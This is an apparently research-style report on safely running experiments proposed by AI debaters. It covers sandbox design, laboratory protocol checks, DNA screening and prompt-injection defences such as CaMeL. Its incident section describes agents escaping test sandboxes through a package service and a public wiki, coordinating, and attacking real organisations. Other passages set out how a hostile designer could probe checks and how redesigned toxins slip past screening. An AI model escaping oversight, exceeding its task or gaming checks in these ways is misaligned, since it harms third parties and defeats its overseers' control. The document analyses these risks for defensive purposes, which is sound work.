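The output in step 5 is a whole number from 0 to 15, so each experiment can carry out only 4 bits of information. Smuggling out a 100-gigabyte AI model would take 200 billion experiments. But a 128-bit secret key would take only 32, which is another reason to keep keys out of the sandbox. The judge still can't assume the output is accurate, because even a single number can be false or misleading.

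Step 6 prevents bad experiments from building on each other, which can greatly reduce the chance of disaster, as the earlier table of repeated periods showed. But it also destroys evidence, so the executor should record the run from outside the sandbox and store the record where only investigators can see it. The judge would still see only the number the experiment returns.

Neither debater should have any say in the sandbox's settings. Rashidi found that all the enforcement methods in the 39 papers assume that whoever writes the rules is honest. If the proposer wrote both its program and the sandbox's configuration, it could leave a gap in the sandbox.

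The executor also has to check that the settings work. Before the real run, it can start a harmless program that tries to connect to the internet and use too much memory, and confirm that both attempts fail. It should test the emergency stop in the same way. AI Engineer's guide calls for tests of blocked traffic and resource limits as evidence that a sandbox works as its owner claims. The incidents of 2026 suggest that these tests are worth running.

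### Agents that left their test environments in 2026

These incidents are the best public evidence about whether sandboxes can contain capable AI systems, although none of the agents was a debater or was running an experiment to settle a debate. Most were taking tests of hacking ability, in which developers deliberately turn off some safeguards to see what a model can do.

The most serious incident took place in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and this service could reach the internet. OpenAI had assumed that agents could use the service only to install software. Instead, the agents used it to exchange messages and get online, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An investigation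 by Wijk and colleagues, published by METR (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of the agents joined the attack.

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes. OpenAI's network controls at first blocked one of the agents from reaching the internet, but it then got around those controls through the package service.

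OpenAI also had several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting online. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the tests, but the staff on call advised against stopping them. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the package service. It fixed the known problems and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents got online again the next day through a different flaw.

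After the incident, OpenAI removed the package service from these sandboxes and required microVMs. It also began adding separate network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding computer cluster, so that a failure in one would not be enough for a breach. OpenAI estimated that its newer monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning as they work, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

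The July incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in six of those runs, the earliest in April. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, both believed the sandbox was offline, but a misunderstanding between them had left the connection on, and nobody had checked.

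The organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. In one run, a model also published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers, including one belonging to a security company that the model did not know existed. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs. It said it would expand monitoring of test records and check its partners' systems more rigorously. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also lists a temporary halt in training and organisational changes.

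Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That is a very low error rate by the standards of most software tests, but it is more than 40 times the one-in-a-million rate needed to keep the risk of a disaster below 1% over 10,000 experiments.

In the next incident, the testers had deliberately left internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under permissive conditions to find out what they can do. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All the attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026).

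AISI's test relied on agents to stay within their assigned task but didn't give them an explicit list of what was forbidden online. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, AISI named the missing instructions, the deliberate internet access and the disabled safeguards among five possible contributing factors. AISI ended the tests after noticing unusual data transfers. Under AISI's guidance, the people responsible for each test decide whether to allow network access, so here they had knowingly accepted the risk and underestimated it.

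On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot using a kind of traffic that its sandbox's network filter did not cover. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) summarises the company's account. An alarm went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but staff had to end it by hand about two and a half hours after the alarm. OpenAI abandoned that model's training and paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

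In September, OpenAI also acknowledged that in June its agents had used a public website to store information and coordinate with each other (eSecurity Planet, *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*). Agents can therefore communicate through a harmless site if it lets visitors write as well as read.

### Careless mistakes or capable agents?

One interpretation is that these were ordinary mistakes that more careful organisations could avoid. Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its models reached the internet through a connection that somebody had left open, then got into systems through weak passwords and other basic problems. AISI had itself turned on the internet connection. OpenAI had weeks of warnings before July, and testing the automatic stop might have shown that it didn't work.

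Instructions also seem to matter. In preliminary tests after the July incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the agents ran with the instructions and software that customers use. Anthropic thought that its models would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had clearly identified which systems were part of the test. But a hostile debater would ignore instructions, so an executor that may face one can't rely on them.

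The other interpretation is that people will always make some mistakes, and capable systems will find them. The July incident is the best evidence. OpenAI discovered the intrusion, fixed the problems it knew about and restarted the tests, and agents found another way out within about a day. They used flaws that neither OpenAI nor the maker of the package service had known about. OpenAI concluded that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It also warned that new gaps appear when several harmless-looking changes combine, so a sandbox may become unsafe after passing its tests.

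These explanations are compatible, and a simple invented model shows how they fit together. Suppose a sandbox has *m* flaws that nobody has fixed, and each run has a probability *q* of finding any particular one. If every search is independent, the chance that at least one of *N* runs finds a way out is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*mN*).

Careful engineering reduces *m*, while more capable agents increase *q*. With one flaw and *q* at one in 10,000, the chance is about 1% over 100 runs and 63% over 10,000. If better agents raise *q* to one in 1,000, these figures become 9.5% and 99.995%. If there were ten flaws to begin with, engineers would have to remove nine to cancel out a tenfold increase in *q*. The model understates the risk by treating runs as independent. In July, the agents shared what they found, so one agent's discovery helped hundreds of others.

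The four main incidents give an executor good reason to remove connections instead of filtering them. In each, the agents had some route to the internet: a package service, a connection left on by mistake, one left on deliberately, or a gap in a filter. A filter has to handle every kind of traffic correctly, and people have to update it as the system changes. Checking that a cable is unplugged is much easier, though Anthropic's experience shows why someone should still do it.

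The incidents don't show that a microVM with no network connection is safe, since none of them tested one. OpenAI's agents took control of the virtual machine that contained their sandboxes, but doing that from inside the machine is different from escaping it. That no escape has been reported is only weak evidence that virtual machines are secure, especially as two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not notice the intrusion.

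It is also unclear how much this record applies to debate. It probably exaggerates the danger in some ways, because developers had told most of these agents to hack something, had turned off safeguards, and had let them work for a long time. On the July message board, 93% of the tasks mentioned were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An ordinary experiment gives much less reason to attempt an escape. Still, Rashidi cites a study in which agents with realistic instructions took harmless but unrequested actions up to 17.1% of the time, so agents also go beyond their task outside hacking tests.

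In other ways, the record may understate the danger. Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own. Usually they were trying to complete the task and believed the real systems were part of it. One model stopped when it realised its target was real. A debater that wanted to cause harm would not stop for that reason, and a losing debater might have as little reason to hold back as an agent with an impossible task.

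The risk also depends on the kind of program. The agents in these incidents could try something else when an attempt failed. A short program that counts failed tests can only carry out an attack its author thought of beforehand, and the opponent may find that attack by reading the code. But the code example also has to run the new model, which can adapt as it works, so the executor would need strong isolation even if it had written the whole program itself.

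## How are laboratory protocols and other physical tests checked before they run?

After running a debater's program, an executor can erase the sandbox and start again from a clean copy. A laboratory can't reset a physical test this way. If a tube bursts and injures a technician, retraining the debaters makes the next experiment safer but doesn't undo the injury.

Physical hazards can also come from combining steps that are safe on their own. A technician can safely seal a tube or heat an open one, but a sealed tube may burst when heated. The executor also may not know what a sample contains. In the code example, it can compare digital fingerprints to confirm that it is running the program the opponent inspected. The laboratory can't check a tube of clear liquid this way, so even though both debaters can read the protocol, it has to trust the label or test the contents.

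Suppose the washing-powder enzyme is new, so the laboratory has to make it from a DNA sequence that the proposer supplies. The protocol is then to seal the enzyme in 20 small tubes, keep them at 50 °C for an hour, add the substance that changes colour, and measure the colour.

### Turning the protocol into fixed commands

The proposer writes its protocol in ordinary English and may add code for the laboratory's robots. The laboratory should not run either directly. It can translate the protocol into a short list of commands that its own staff have written and tested.

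*PUDA* (2026) describes software that lets AI agents operate laboratory equipment by choosing named commands and supplying the settings. The software checks that each command exists and that the protocol has the right structure. Reviewed code then operates the equipment, and the agent can't change that code during the experiment. The agent can also wait for a person's approval before sending certain commands, such as those that heat a reactor or use up a sample.

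For the enzyme, the translation might look like this:

| The proposer's instruction | Command | What the laboratory allows |
|---|---|---|
| Put the enzyme in the tubes | Dispense a named liquid | Liquids on an approved list, up to 1 ml per tube |
| Seal the tubes | Close the lids | Only lids that release pressure |
| Keep them at 50 °C for an hour | Heat for a set time | Up to 60 °C, for up to two hours |
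| Add the colour-changing substance | Dispense a named liquid | Liquids on an approved list, up to 1 ml per tube |
| Measure the colour | Read the colour | One number per tube |

The proposer can't ask for anything the commands don't cover, such as a flame. The translation also turns each of the proposer's choices into a name or number that the opponent can question.

But a protocol can have the right form and still be dangerous. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper about laboratories run by AI, calls this the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". A language model can write a valid instruction to mix two chemicals that give off a poisonous by-product. The translation would pass it as long as the software recognised both chemicals' names.

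### Limits on materials, volumes and temperatures

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that first runs each protocol in a simulated copy of the laboratory. The simulation checks the protocol against rules about how much each container holds, how fast the equipment may shake it, where the moving parts have room to go, and which chemicals must not come into contact. If the protocol breaks a rule, the real run doesn't start.

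Such rules cover only hazards that somebody thought of. A 60 °C limit alone would allow the sealed tubes to be heated to 50 °C. The laboratory also needs a rule about heating closed containers, or lids that make that rule unnecessary.

Rules about combinations also become harder to write as the list of materials grows. With 20 approved liquids, there are 190 possible pairs, which a chemist could review in full, and 1,140 groups of three. With 100 liquids, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, without counting differences in mixing order or temperature. Shortening the list of materials may therefore improve safety more than improving the checking program.

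Software can also look for dangerous combinations of steps by reviewing the whole sequence. In *SciTrace*, Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 80 cases in which a monitor approved each of an AI agent's requests separately, although the complete sequence was unsafe. Their own checker, a language model that considered each request together with all the earlier ones, caught 63.

That is a useful improvement, but another language model, GPT-4o, judged which sequences were unsafe. In an informal comparison on 60 tasks, GPT-4o's safety scores were closer to people's in biology and chemistry than in physics and materials science, so it may judge physical hazards, such as a bursting tube, less reliably than chemical ones, such as a dangerous mixture. The extra checking also made each run about 40% slower, which matters little if the experiment takes a day.

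A checker in a debate should also review earlier experiments. Otherwise, a proposer could split one plan across several disputes and have each part approved separately.

### What people decided in an automated laboratory

Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in detail how checks like these were used in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, to find a cheaper mixture for making a fluorescent protein without growing living cells. It designed 480 plates, each with 384 tiny wells, in six rounds over six months. The best mixture cut the cost per gram by 40% compared with the previous record.

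GPT-5 had much less control than this description suggests. For each plate it filled in a machine-readable form, choosing how much of each approved ingredient should go into each well. People kept most of the decisions that affect safety:

- Ginkgo's staff wrote every protocol that the robots followed.
- The form fixed the layout of the plate, the comparison samples, the number of repeats and the permitted volumes.
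- GPT-5 could suggest new ingredients, but people decided which ones to buy and add to the list.
- People prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that software checked every design before it was run. Some designs failed the check, so the team generated twice as many as it needed. Improving the protocols and handling the ingredients still required human oversight.

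Two of the 480 plates were found to be faulty after they had run. In one, GPT-5 had changed a volume that was supposed to be fixed to make room for other ingredients, so the wells received more than the 20-microlitre limit. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in the wells, and the plate produced no protein.

Smith and colleagues reasonably considered two faults in 480 plates a good result. At the same rate, 10,000 plates would include about 42 faulty ones. Neither fault was dangerous, because the wells were tiny and held ordinary laboratory ingredients. But the first fault got past a limit meant to prevent it, and the team closed the gap only after the plate had run, which would be too late for a dangerous experiment. GPT-5 was also trying to make the protein cheaply, so the two faults show how often a cooperative designer makes mistakes that people notice, not how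 often a hostile one would find a gap.

### Can a language model review the protocol?

A language model could review far more protocols than a human safety officer, but models have done poorly when tested on this. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions about laboratory safety and 404 written scenarios. GPT-4o answered up to 87% of the text-only questions correctly. When the models had to list a scenario's hazards without answer options, none scored above 70%.

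Their average score was about 70% for a scenario's most common hazards but only 53% for problems caused by using equipment or materials improperly. A reviewer should look for exactly these problems in a protocol. GPT-4o-mini scored highest partly because it listed more hazards than other models, and it fell behind GPT-4o when each had to list the same number. A judge has to decide which hazards are real, so a reviewer that lists every conceivable one would be of little use.

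The models in that study date from early 2025 or before. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on 164 tasks, using pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. GPT-5.2 answered 76% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 92% for people. The gap was wider when the models had to spot the hazards themselves and plan what to do. GPT-5.2's combined safety score was then 53.7 out of 100, and people scored 87.3. Models had particular trouble noticing what was unsafe in the pictures.

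A reviewer also has to recognise requests that are meant to cause harm. *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of rejecting risky research requests. GPT-4o alone rejected 65% of the plainly stated requests, and a monitor that combined two specialised checkers rejected 87%. Including seven disguised versions of the requests lowered the averages to 30% for GPT-4o and 79% for the monitor. The most effective disguise got almost half of the requests past the monitor. All of these requests were risky, so the test doesn't show how many harmless protocols the monitor would block.

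SciTrace reports better results on the same set of tasks. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, Swaminathan and colleagues' system kept 95% of the agent's uses of laboratory tools safe. But they also scored the SafeScientist system at 81%, whereas Zhu and colleagues had measured 50% at best with their own monitor, so the two papers must have tested or scored the system differently. For that reason, and because the tools were simulated, the numbers are better for comparing methods within one paper than for predicting how often a real laboratory would have an accident.

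### Screening the DNA and the customer

To make the new enzyme, the laboratory would normally order the DNA that encodes it from a manufacturer. Many manufacturers screen the sequence and the customer before filling an order. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that software compares the order with databases of known pathogens, toxins and other sequences of concern, and flags close matches for review. The company also checks who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate, and whether the stated purpose is plausible. According to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*, the UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have put forward guidance or legislation on screening.

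The software works well on known sequences. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, NIST, the US standards institute, sent the developers of several screening tools a blinded set of harmless and hazardous sequences. Every tool found more than 95% of the hazardous sequences and classified more than 97% of the set correctly.

A harmful protein is harder to recognise once somebody has redesigned it. *The Paraphrase Project* summarises a 2025 study in *Science* by Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues from Microsoft and several partners, including DNA companies. They used AI design tools to produce about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through screening software. They worked entirely on computers.

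Before any fix, at least one tool flagged only about 23% of the variants, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that the team spent ten months on the problem and distributed a software fix to DNA companies worldwide.

News reports differ on how much the correction helped. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* says the software still missed about 3% of variants, while eWeek's average detection rate of 72% implies it missed 28%. The 3% figure may cover only the variants most likely to work, since the study's summary claims the large improvement for that group. A later paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, gave the four corrected tools a harder test. Two already did better than US guidance asks, and the other two improved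 after an upgrade.

The difference between 3% and 28% would matter a great deal to an executor. Suppose debaters submit 10,000 sequences, and one in a thousand is a redesigned harmful protein. If screening misses 3% of the harmful ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 26%. If it misses 28%, the chance is 96%. Some of the proteins that got through wouldn't work, but the laboratory couldn't tell which without making them.

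*Beyond sequence similarity* explains that screening can rule out only known threats and their close variants. A sequence that passes might be a harmless enzyme or a harmful protein that resembles nothing in the database.

Checking the customer doesn't solve this problem, and it works especially badly in a debate because the DNA company would be checking the laboratory, which is the honest executor, instead of the untrusted debater that designed the sequence. The laboratory has a real address, a good reputation and a plausible reason to order an enzyme. It should at least tell the company where the sequence came from.

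Letting the laboratory choose the DNA would be safer still. If the debaters' dispute is about an enzyme already on sale, the laboratory can buy it from its usual supplier. If the enzyme has to be new, the laboratory can require its sequence to be very close to that of a well-studied, harmless enzyme. This works like a list of permitted commands. But a small change can alter what a protein does, so the laboratory should make only a little of the new enzyme. It could also make the enzyme without living cells, as OpenAI and Ginkgo did, so that nothing in the tube can grow.

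### The biosafety officer, the small trial and the stop control

A laboratory's biosafety officer, who assesses biological risks, can ask about matters that the commands leave out, such as who will be in the room, what they will wear and where the waste will go. The officer can also ask the laboratory to sequence the DNA when it arrives. This would show whether the company sent the right DNA, but not whether the ordered sequence is harmless.

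Expert reviewers also miss hazards. The people in Sun and colleagues' test scored well below 100 on tasks designed to contain recognisable hazards. A real protocol might contain a hazard that neither the officer nor the debaters have seen before.

The laboratory can check for unexpected reactions by running a small trial first, with a tenth of a millilitre in one tube behind a screen. If the mixture froths or heats up, the technicians will find out while there is very little of it.

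A reaction that stays cool in a small trial can overheat at a larger scale, because the surface through which heat escapes grows more slowly than the volume. In containers of the same shape, each tenfold increase in volume means that about 2.2 times as much heat has to escape through every square centimetre. From a tenth of a millilitre to a litre, the increase is about 22-fold. The laboratory should therefore scale up in steps and measure the temperature at each one.

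The container can affect the result even when the volume stays the same. In 20-microlitre reactions, one of GPT-5's mixtures made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in ordinary tubes but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates. Smith and colleagues thought the tubes probably let in more oxygen. A trial in the wrong container could be just as misleading about a hazard.

The last check is a way to stop the experiment. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes software that would monitor a run and start a planned shutdown if a step took too long, the measurements became unreliable or the safety margin got too small. The design still needs testing on real equipment.

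A stop control only helps if a person or sensor notices the problem before the damage is done, and it can't undo some steps, such as mixing two liquids. Stopping at the wrong moment can also make things worse, for example by switching off a cooling pump. The laboratory therefore has to decide in advance how to shut down each step safely. For the enzyme, it would switch off the heater, leave the lids closed and call a technician. The heater should also have a cut-out that works without the laboratory's software, because a chemical reaction may cause harm in less than the two and a half hours that OpenAI's staff needed when their automatic stop failed.

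A stop control is not enough for some hazards. Sun and colleagues sorted laboratory situations into four levels of risk. A robot may continue a harmless task, must check or correct itself when the risk is low, must stop and alert a person when it is moderate, and must refuse to start at the highest level.

### Cyber tests on real systems

Tests of computer security can also affect the real world. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a flaw in an online shop's software would let a stranger read customers' addresses. The executor could install the same software on a practice network isolated from all other computers and fill it with invented customer records. If the test damages something, the executor restores a clean copy.

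Testing the live shop instead could interrupt sales or expose real addresses, and nobody can undo a leak once a stranger has read the data. But the practice network may not settle the dispute, because the real shop may have different settings or an extra layer of protection. As with any other proxy, the debaters should agree beforehand to accept the practice network's result.

If they can't agree, the executor needs the owner's permission before testing the live system. In many countries, entering a computer system without permission is a crime. The owner and its customers would also suffer most of the damage, and neither the judge nor the debaters can accept that risk for them. Kovařík and Carey's model of dangerous experiments leaves out the target's owner. The owner also knows which parts of the system are fragile and whether the backups work. If its staff know about the test, they can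 stop it if it goes wrong, and they won't confuse it with a real attack.

To be useful, the permission has to name the systems, times and actions allowed, and give both sides a contact who can halt the test. The owner should know that an untrusted AI designed the test. If the shop rents its servers from another company, that company may also have to agree.

A program can exceed the agreed limits even when the owner has permitted the test. In 2026, Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The executor's network should therefore be able to reach only the systems covered by the permission. Often the owner could answer the question more safely by checking its own settings and reporting yes or no, although it may have a reason to say that its shop is secure even if it isn't.

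### Careless designers and dishonest ones

Most of these checks come from laboratories where the designer is trying to do good science and sometimes makes mistakes. Zhu and colleagues tested what happens when somebody pushes the designer towards unsafe choices. An AI agent chose settings for simulated laboratory equipment in 120 risky situations. 43.3% of its choices were safe with ordinary instructions, but only 5.8% were safe with malicious ones. Adding a monitor raised these figures to 50.0% and 47.5%, which removed most of the effect of the malicious instructions but still left about half of the choices unsafe.

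The agent in that test was following bad instructions and had no chance to study the monitor and plan around it, but a dishonest debater might do both. Whether a check still works against such a debater depends mostly on whether it relies on what the debater says.

| Check | What it relies on | Is it useful against a dishonest designer? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed commands | Code written by the laboratory | Yes, against anything the commands can't do |
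| Limits on settings | Somebody having foreseen the hazard | Yes, if the equipment enforces them |
| Approved materials | The laboratory's own suppliers | Yes, if the proposer supplies nothing |
| Language-model review | The protocol as written | Only slightly, as the designer can revise until it passes |
| DNA screening | Resemblance to known threats | Partly, and less against new designs |
| Customer screening | The laboratory's identity and purpose | No, because the designer isn't the customer |
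| Biosafety officer | The description, plus any independent tests | Only as far as the officer tests the claims |
| Small trial | The hazard appearing early and at small scale | Partly, as the designer can choose one that doesn't |
| Stop control | A warning that comes in time | Yes, against slow hazards |
| Owner's permission | A true account of the cyber test | Only if the network enforces its limits |

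From the fourth of the six rounds onwards, GPT-5 could read the software that checked its designs. This access makes sense for a cooperative designer, which can use it to avoid proposals that would fail, but a hostile designer could use it to search for gaps like the one that let through the overfilled plate.

It is better to set limits that make even the worst permitted protocol tolerable than to keep the rules secret. The opponent needs the rules to point out violations, and a proposer can learn a lot about them from which of its protocols the laboratory rejects. As an example of such limits, suppose the laboratory buys the enzyme itself and allows only harmless liquids, 1 ml tubes, lids that release pressure and a heater that can't exceed 60 °C. A hostile proposer can then waste a day and 20 tubes, or produce a misleading result, but it can't do much physical harm.

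## Can the result of an experiment manipulate the judge or the system that runs it?

Limits on equipment and materials can stop a hostile proposer from doing much physical harm, but the result can still mislead its reader in four ways.

| Kind of manipulation | How it works | A harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The output contains text that an AI judge or executor wrongly treats as an instruction | A program's log ends with "write your report in French", and the AI judge does |
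| Appeal to human bias | An accurate result arrives in a form that exploits how people think | A bar chart of cheating rates of 20% and 18% starts its axis at 17%, so one bar is three times as tall as the other |
| Corrupted measurement | The reading is false | A protocol adds a dye to the enzyme, and the colour reader mistakes the dye for enzyme activity |
| Misleading test | The reading is true, but the proposer chose the test because its result suggests the wrong answer | A café owner who claims the café is quiet invites a visitor to measure the noise at three o'clock on a Monday |

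Prompt injection works because a language model receives both instructions and data as text and can confuse the two. People have other weaknesses, including belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits their existing beliefs. Irving and colleagues worried that if a debater opened with a falsehood the judge already believed, the other debater might be unable to change the judge's mind. Similarly, a judge who expects the change in training to reduce cheating may not look closely at a result that confirms that expectation.

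All four kinds of manipulation are in the report that the executor deliberately releases, so a better sandbox doesn't stop them. An inspector could find an injected instruction because it doesn't belong in a log, or a corrupted reading because it is false. But even perfect containment and a perfect inspection of the data can fail to stop a misleading test, because the program only returns a true answer to the wrong question. The earlier five-minute test of an enzyme that fades within an hour is an example.

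### How a true result can mislead

In the code example, suppose that the change in training reduces the share of tasks on which the model cheats from 20% to 18%. The proposer has claimed that it halves cheating, so it should lose. But it knows that the change works well on short tasks, which make up a fifth of the total, and that the new model makes fewer edits each time it cheats. (These numbers are invented.)

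| What the program measures | Old model | New model | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks with cheating | 20% | 18% | Down by a tenth |
| Share of short tasks with cheating | 20% | 8% | Down by 60% |
| Edits made in order to cheat, per 100 tasks | 80 | 36 | Down by 55% |

Every figure is accurate, and the proposer could defend any of these tests. Short tasks cost less to run, and counting edits gives more weight to serious cheating. But only the test in the top row answers the judge's question. The second test leaves out the longer tasks, on which cheating has risen from 20% to 20.5%.

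Kovařík and Carey show how selection can mislead a judge even when both sides present evidence. In one version of their model, both debaters reveal their strongest evidence first. The pieces of evidence are independent, so each one multiplies the odds of an answer by a fixed amount. Suppose the judge starts with even odds. The honest debater has ten pieces of evidence that each double the odds of the true answer, and its opponent has three that each quadruple the odds of the false answer. All the evidence together favours the true answer by 2¹⁰ to 4³, or 16 to 1. But if each side has time to present only three pieces, the judge will favour the false answer by 4³ to 2³, or 8 to 1.

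The judge's error comes from evidence that nobody has revealed. The honest debater still has seven pieces left, which together would multiply the odds in favour of the truth by 2⁷ = 128, moving them from 8 to 1 against to 16 to 1 in favour. More time would help, and so would a judge who asked why a debater had chosen its evidence. The judge in this model never asks this.

A debater can also distract the judge with true facts, as in Kovařík and Carey's example of the unlikely problem and its equally unlikely fix. In a large set of results, such as a log of 10,000 runs, a few runs will have taken unusually long or stopped early, perhaps because a server restarted. The losing debater can point to these runs one after another, and if the judge runs out of patience before hearing the explanations, a sound experiment will look unreliable.

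They also suggest that a debate is probably a poor guide to the truth if reversing the debaters' speaking order greatly affects who wins. A judge could check this for a disputed result by having two people hear the arguments in opposite orders.

### Do short statements limit the danger?

Irving and colleagues favoured short statements because a debater would probably need several of them to manipulate the judge, which gives the opponent a chance to expose the attempt before it is complete.

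This argument doesn't cover an experiment's output by default, because even a very long output arrives all at once, so the opponent can't respond partway through. The judge may also trust it more than a debater's statement because it looks like evidence. The executor can fix some of this by cutting the output to one line and letting the opponent comment on it before the judge decides. But even one line may be enough to manipulate an AI judge, since the instruction to write in French is only five words long.

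A true result can mislead the judge even when it is short. In the digit game, every piece of evidence was a single true pixel, but a liar that had named its false digit in advance still won 11.1% of the six-pixel debates. Most of its wins were false claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8.

Irving and colleagues suspected that the rules were partly to blame. Debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the written digit, and a 5 shares many of those with an 8. This prevented an honest debater from refuting the "8" by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have a white stroke. A similar problem arises when a judge lets the proposer choose what to measure and gives the opponent no way to measure what is missing.

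### Return a number instead of text

The simplest defence against prompt injection is to let no free text out of the experiment. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) divides an AI agent into two parts. One part reads untrusted material but cannot act. It can send the part that acts only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list the designer wrote beforehand. None of these can express a new instruction. A long enough list of numbers could encode a message, so the paper also limits the length of such lists.

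They built three agents this way: one for shopping, one for scheduling meetings and one for fixing software bugs. The shopping agent, for example, received two scores from 0 to 10 in place of each customer review, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for how relevant it was. No injection attack in their tests succeeded against the three protected agents.

The code example already exports only a whole number from 0 to 15, and a few lines of ordinary code can reject anything else. The restriction also helps a human judge, because it keeps out charts and long commentary that could sway them.

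A numerical result can still be false. For example, a corrupted program can report 3 when the true count is 11. Jacob and colleagues explicitly left false data out of their threat model, so a fake review full of praise could still earn a high score.

A judge who sees only a number also misses anything that nobody planned to measure, such as the new model finding an unfamiliar way to cheat or the enzyme turning cloudy. The executor can recover a little of this information by adding a fixed category, "something unexpected happened", and having staff examine the sealed log whenever it is reported. A hostile program could trigger this category to get people to read the log, so whoever opens it should have no part in deciding the debate.

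### Keep the reader apart from the part that can act

Some experiments produce text that a language model has to read. In the code example, a language model might have to read the new model's work to decide whether the new model cheated. The executor can then limit what the reading model can do.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this in four steps:

1. A planning model reads only the trusted request and writes a short program listing the actions to take.
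2. Separate software runs that program.
3. Whenever a step involves untrusted text, a second model reads the text. It has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The software records where each value came from and checks it against security rules before using it in an action.

In a debate, the plan might be to start the sandbox, collect the new model's work, have the second model label each piece "cheated" or "did not cheat", count the labels, and record the winner. Text inside the work can't add a step, such as sending an email, to this plan.

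*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, while completing about as many tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the protection holds when several agents work together. It adapted AgentDojo for teams in which one agent delegates work to others, and made 949 attacks on each of five models in each arrangement.

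| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded, average of five models |
|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL inside each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL inside and between agents | 0.0% |

The models in this average differed widely. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. Attacks tailored to a particular defence generally succeed more often than standard tests like this one suggest. Even for the attacks in this test, no successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

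The attacks that succeeded even though CaMeL protected each agent all worked the same way. One agent correctly handled untrusted text as data, then included it in a request to another agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The same thing could easily happen in a debate if an AI executor summarised an experiment's output and put the summary in the AI judge's instructions. Even if both systems were well protected individually, text from the untrusted program would reach the judge as part of a trusted message. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and using software to keep anything derived from a tool's output out of the instruction channel.

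Even with this separation, the untrusted text can determine which planned branch the system takes, and so who wins the debate. If the second model mislabels eight pieces of honest work as cheating, the system will follow its plan correctly and still record the wrong winner. *CaMeLoT* (2026) also notes that isolating the planner may not stop an attacker from manipulating the data used in a correctly chosen action. For the enzyme, a fixed plan might be to heat the tubes to whatever temperature an earlier test recommended. An attacker could manipulate that temperature without changing the plan, so the laboratory still needs its 60 °C limit.

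The main drawback is reduced flexibility. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for AI services, points out that these designs cannot express a task whose steps have to depend on untrusted data. A scientist who sees a strange result would usually design a follow-up test, but a CaMeL plan can include only the follow-ups that somebody thought of beforehand. On a test of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that putting CaMeL inside each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Extending the protection between agents lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average.

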